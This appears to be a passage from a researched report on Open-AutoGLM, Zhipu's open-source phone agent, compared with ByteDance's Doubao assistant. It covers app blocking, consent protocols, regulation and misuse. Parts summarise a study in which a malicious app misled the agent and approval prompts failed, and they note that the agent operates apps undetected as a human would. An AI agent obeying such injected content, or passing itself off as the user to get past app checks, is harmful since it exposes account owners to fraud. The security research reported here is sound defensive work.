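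The entry contradicts itself on sandboxing. Its technical section says the agent works in "Sandboxed cloud computers", and Zhipu's release essay also describes an isolated cloud phone. This is probably because each reviewer handled one category of fields for all the agents, so one person could have recorded the cloud computers while another looked for a published containment policy and found none. The guardrails field has a similar problem. Elsewhere the entry records that users must step in for logins, payments and decisions to publish a blog post, and that they can pause or stop the agent at any time. Someone who read only the safety section would think the agent had fewer safeguards than the full entry records.

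Little of this applies to Open-AutoGLM. The hosted product was closed-source and used GLM-4.5 and GLM-4.5V, which are much larger than the released model. The reviewers checked the hosted product's price on 9 December 2025, just after the open release. They would probably have excluded the open package under their rules, which require agents to work with minimal configuration and no software engineering skill. It would eventually have met their popularity threshold of 20,000 GitHub stars for open-source projects, although stars measure interest better than use. By May 2026, *Open-AutoGLM* ranked in the top 1.9% of projects on SourcePulse.

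The entry observes that the hosted agent operates the screen as a person would and adds nothing to its requests that identifies it as a machine. That observation does apply to both systems. App companies were already fighting over such behaviour when Zhipu published its code.

### The Doubao phone

Early press reports on the open release mostly passed on Zhipu's claims. TechNode, citing Blue Whale Finance, repeated a description of AutoGLM as the first model to show stable "on-device" phone use, although the model normally runs on a server. The financial news service 智通財經 (2025) compared AutoGLM's abilities to the "Doubao Phone" demonstration. Neither short report included a test or discussed what happens when the agent taps the wrong button.

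ByteDance had launched its Doubao Phone Assistant a week earlier, on 1 December 2025, on the Nubia M153, a ZTE phone that cost 3,499 yuan (US$495) and was available only to developers and industry professionals. Problems began within days, as Li, Lv and Zheng (2025) reported in *WeChat, Chinese Banking Apps Block ByteDance's New AI Mobile Agent*. Users said that WeChat logged them out with a message about an abnormal login environment. The apps of Agricultural Bank of China and China Construction Bank told users to turn the assistant off before continuing. *China's Agentic AI Controversy* (Sacks, 2026) adds Alibaba's shopping site Taobao and its payment service Alipay to these apps.

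WeChat denied targeting the assistant and suggested that its security controls had reacted automatically. According to Sacks, the banks worried that they couldn't tell the agent's actions from the customer's, which makes fraud possible. ByteDance's assistant could simulate touches in other apps through INJECT_EVENTS, a permission that phone makers usually reserve for their own system software. ByteDance replied that it used the permission only with the user's explicit consent. It also said that the assistant would not make payments or verify the user's identity, and that ByteDance did not store screen content in the cloud or train on it.

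Some observers saw the dispute as commercial. Zhou Jingping, chief security officer at the security firm Knownsec, told Li and colleagues at Yicai that the underlying issue was control of the gateway to user data, which internet companies regard as their lifeline. Sacks quotes Sang Jitao, a professor at Beijing Jiaotong University, who said the phone had "taken a bite out of someone else's cake". This is compatible with the security explanation, because an app that loses advertising views to an agent still has a security problem if it can't tell a customer from a thief.

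ByteDance quickly made concessions, announcing on 5 December that it would adjust the assistant's abilities in certain scenarios (China Daily, 2025). Singapore Polytechnic's *Why ByteDance's AI Phone Hit a Wall* (2025) says the restrictions covered finance, rewards and gaming. The OECD's *ByteDance AI Smartphone Triggers App Restrictions and User Harms in China* (2025) also lists account suspensions and app crashes, but its summary is weaker evidence because it is AI-generated.

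### Asking the apps for permission

ByteDance's second phone, the Nubia NaviX Ultra, went on sale on 16 September 2026. A reporter tried it that day for 每日经济新闻's *“豆包手机二代”落地* (2026) and couldn't get the assistant to post, order food or shop in apps including WeChat, Xiaohongshu, Meituan and Taobao. The assistant could still use ByteDance's own products.

The newspaper traced the limits to ByteDance's new Screen Automation Execution Protocol, through which an app can declare whether an AI assistant may operate its screens. For 30 days from 14 September, the assistant was not to operate any third-party app that had not agreed. After that, ByteDance would also let it operate apps that had not responded, according to their level of risk, but would always respect an explicit refusal.

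This is weaker than the word "permission" suggests, because after mid-October the assistant could work in the app of a company that never replied. It is still a large retreat from the first phone's approach. Hsiao (2026), in *ByteDance's second AI-agent phone drops forced automation for permission*, judged that most apps were not yet letting the agent in. Other phone makers have negotiated with individual app companies. By July 2026, OPPO had connected its assistant to Alipay's Abao (阿宝) service, according to 雷科技's *WAIC 2026手机观察* (2026).

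### Why the objections also reach an open agent

*Blind Gods and Broken Screens* (2026) contrasts AutoGLM, which controls a phone through Android's debugging or accessibility tools, with the Doubao phone's agent, which is built into the operating system. Complaints about the special permission that ZTE granted to ByteDance therefore don't apply directly to Open-AutoGLM, but the banks' complaint does, because apps generally treat its taps, like Doubao's, as if a person had made them.

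WeChat, Taobao and banks have made no known public statements about Open-AutoGLM. Their security controls may well react to it as they did to Doubao, but the Doubao reports don't establish that.

An open agent is harder to stop. When app companies objected to Doubao, ByteDance could change the product for all its users, but Zhipu can't change copies of Open-AutoGLM already on other people's computers. A declaration like ByteDance's protocol also works only if the agent's program checks for it, and anyone running Open-AutoGLM could delete that check. Hosted AutoGLM is more like Doubao in this respect, because one company runs it.

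App companies can still defend their apps by blocking their use while USB debugging is on, preventing screenshots on more pages, or requiring a face scan before a payment. But a ban on debugging would also shut out programmers who use it for ordinary work, and extra face scans would inconvenience every customer.

### What people have said about Open-AutoGLM itself

Comments on Open-AutoGLM come mainly from researchers and people who installed it. No named lawyer or government official is known to have assessed it, and most of the named experts in the Doubao dispute were not talking about it.

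The most serious criticism comes from Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), researchers at the security company QAX and several universities. *(A)I Sees What You Don't* reports that a malicious app already on the phone could mislead all five open-source agents they tested, including Open-AutoGLM. The researchers warn that approval prompts offer little protection in such cases, because the misled model usually decides whether a prompt appears. They recommend that the effect of an action determine when the agent asks for approval. The agents' code repositories also had no dedicated channel for reporting security flaws privately, so the researchers had to use public project contacts and outside reporting services. The tests show that such attacks are possible but do not establish that they are common, and the researchers expect less risk for people who install apps only from carefully vetted stores.

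That study also supports one of the best arguments for the open release. Outsiders could examine how the package works and propose specific fixes, whereas the Index's reviewers had to rely on what Zhipu disclosed about its closed product. Anyone running Open-AutoGLM can adopt a fix without waiting for Zhipu, which matters because the project's development has slowed.

The other arguments in the agent's favour come from Zhipu itself, which says that users keep their data and small developers don't need a phone maker's permission. A recent dispute gives users more reason to want to keep their data. TechNode's *Zhipu open-sources ZCode after data dispute and plans no-retention controls for MaaS* (2026) reports that Zhipu apologised over data handling in its coding tool ZCode, and that its planned no-retention option for hosted models has exceptions, including for legal and security purposes.

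The wider criticisms of phone agents came from people discussing Doubao or agents in general, rather than Open-AutoGLM. Sacks asks what happens to bystanders whose information appears in shared chats and files, a question that also applies to Open-AutoGLM's screenshots. Pradeep Reddy Varakantham, a computer scientist at Singapore Management University, raised concerns about errors and accountability when an agent acts without the user's explicit approval. He also objected that ZTE had given Doubao its permissions without the app developers' consent, and suggested that apps and agents might coexist through paid interfaces and shared revenue.

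Responsibility for a mistake is harder to assign with an open package. If the Doubao assistant orders the wrong thing, the customer can at least complain to ByteDance or ZTE. With Open-AutoGLM, one person may have altered the approval step, another company may host the model, and Zhipu's licences disclaim any warranty. The account owner would probably bear the loss first, even if a court later assigned it to someone else.

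### Rules and reports of misuse

On the day the first Doubao phone appeared, a Chinese industry body, the Cloud Computing Standards and Open Source Promotion Committee, published guidelines on how agents should interact with apps. According to Li and colleagues, the guidelines prohibit agents from getting around an app's verification measures by simulating the user. Open-AutoGLM's manual takeover fits this rule when it works, because the user enters the password or code. The committee also envisages "dual authorization", presumably from both the user and the app, but acknowledges that a robust system for it will take time. Open-AutoGLM has no step for obtaining the app's consent.

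It is unsettled whose permission a phone agent should need. Sacks sets out two positions: the agent might have to get authorisation from each app, or the phone owner's instruction might be enough because the data on the phone belongs to the owner. A similar argument reached an American court in November 2025, when Amazon sued Perplexity AI, whose browser agent shops on users' behalf. Amazon accused the company of breaking its terms, and Perplexity answered that people have a right to use their own AI tools.

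Chinese regulators have started with products built into phones. In July 2026 the Cyberspace Administration of China published its first separate list of registered AI services for phones, according to *豆包把Agent手机从演示做成了日常* (奇点湃, 2026). 雷科技 names all seven services, which include Nubia's Doubao model and services from Apple, Huawei and other phone makers, but not Open-AutoGLM. Its absence from the list doesn't make Open-AutoGLM illegal, since it is downloadable software and not a service supplied with a phone. A manufacturer that built it into a phone might well need to register the result.

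China's labelling rules for AI-generated content, in effect since September 2025, are more directly relevant to comments and reviews. The Index's entry records Zhipu's claim that the hosted product complies with them. The reviewers found no evidence that the agent identifies itself to people other than its user, such as someone reading a comment it posted.

There is little documented misuse of Open-AutoGLM. The closest case is in *AI Account Automation* (2025), a short summary of a post on the Chinese forum Linux.do. The poster combined the package with other AI models to manage accounts on Douyin and Xiaohongshu, built a visual control panel because the package was weak at running several processes together, and reported needing only an hour a day. The summary doesn't mention fake likes, deceptive posts or the number of accounts, so this could be a small business saving time or the beginnings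 of an engagement farm. The case shows that within two weeks of the release, someone had adapted the package to run social media accounts, despite Zhipu's notice restricting it to research and learning.
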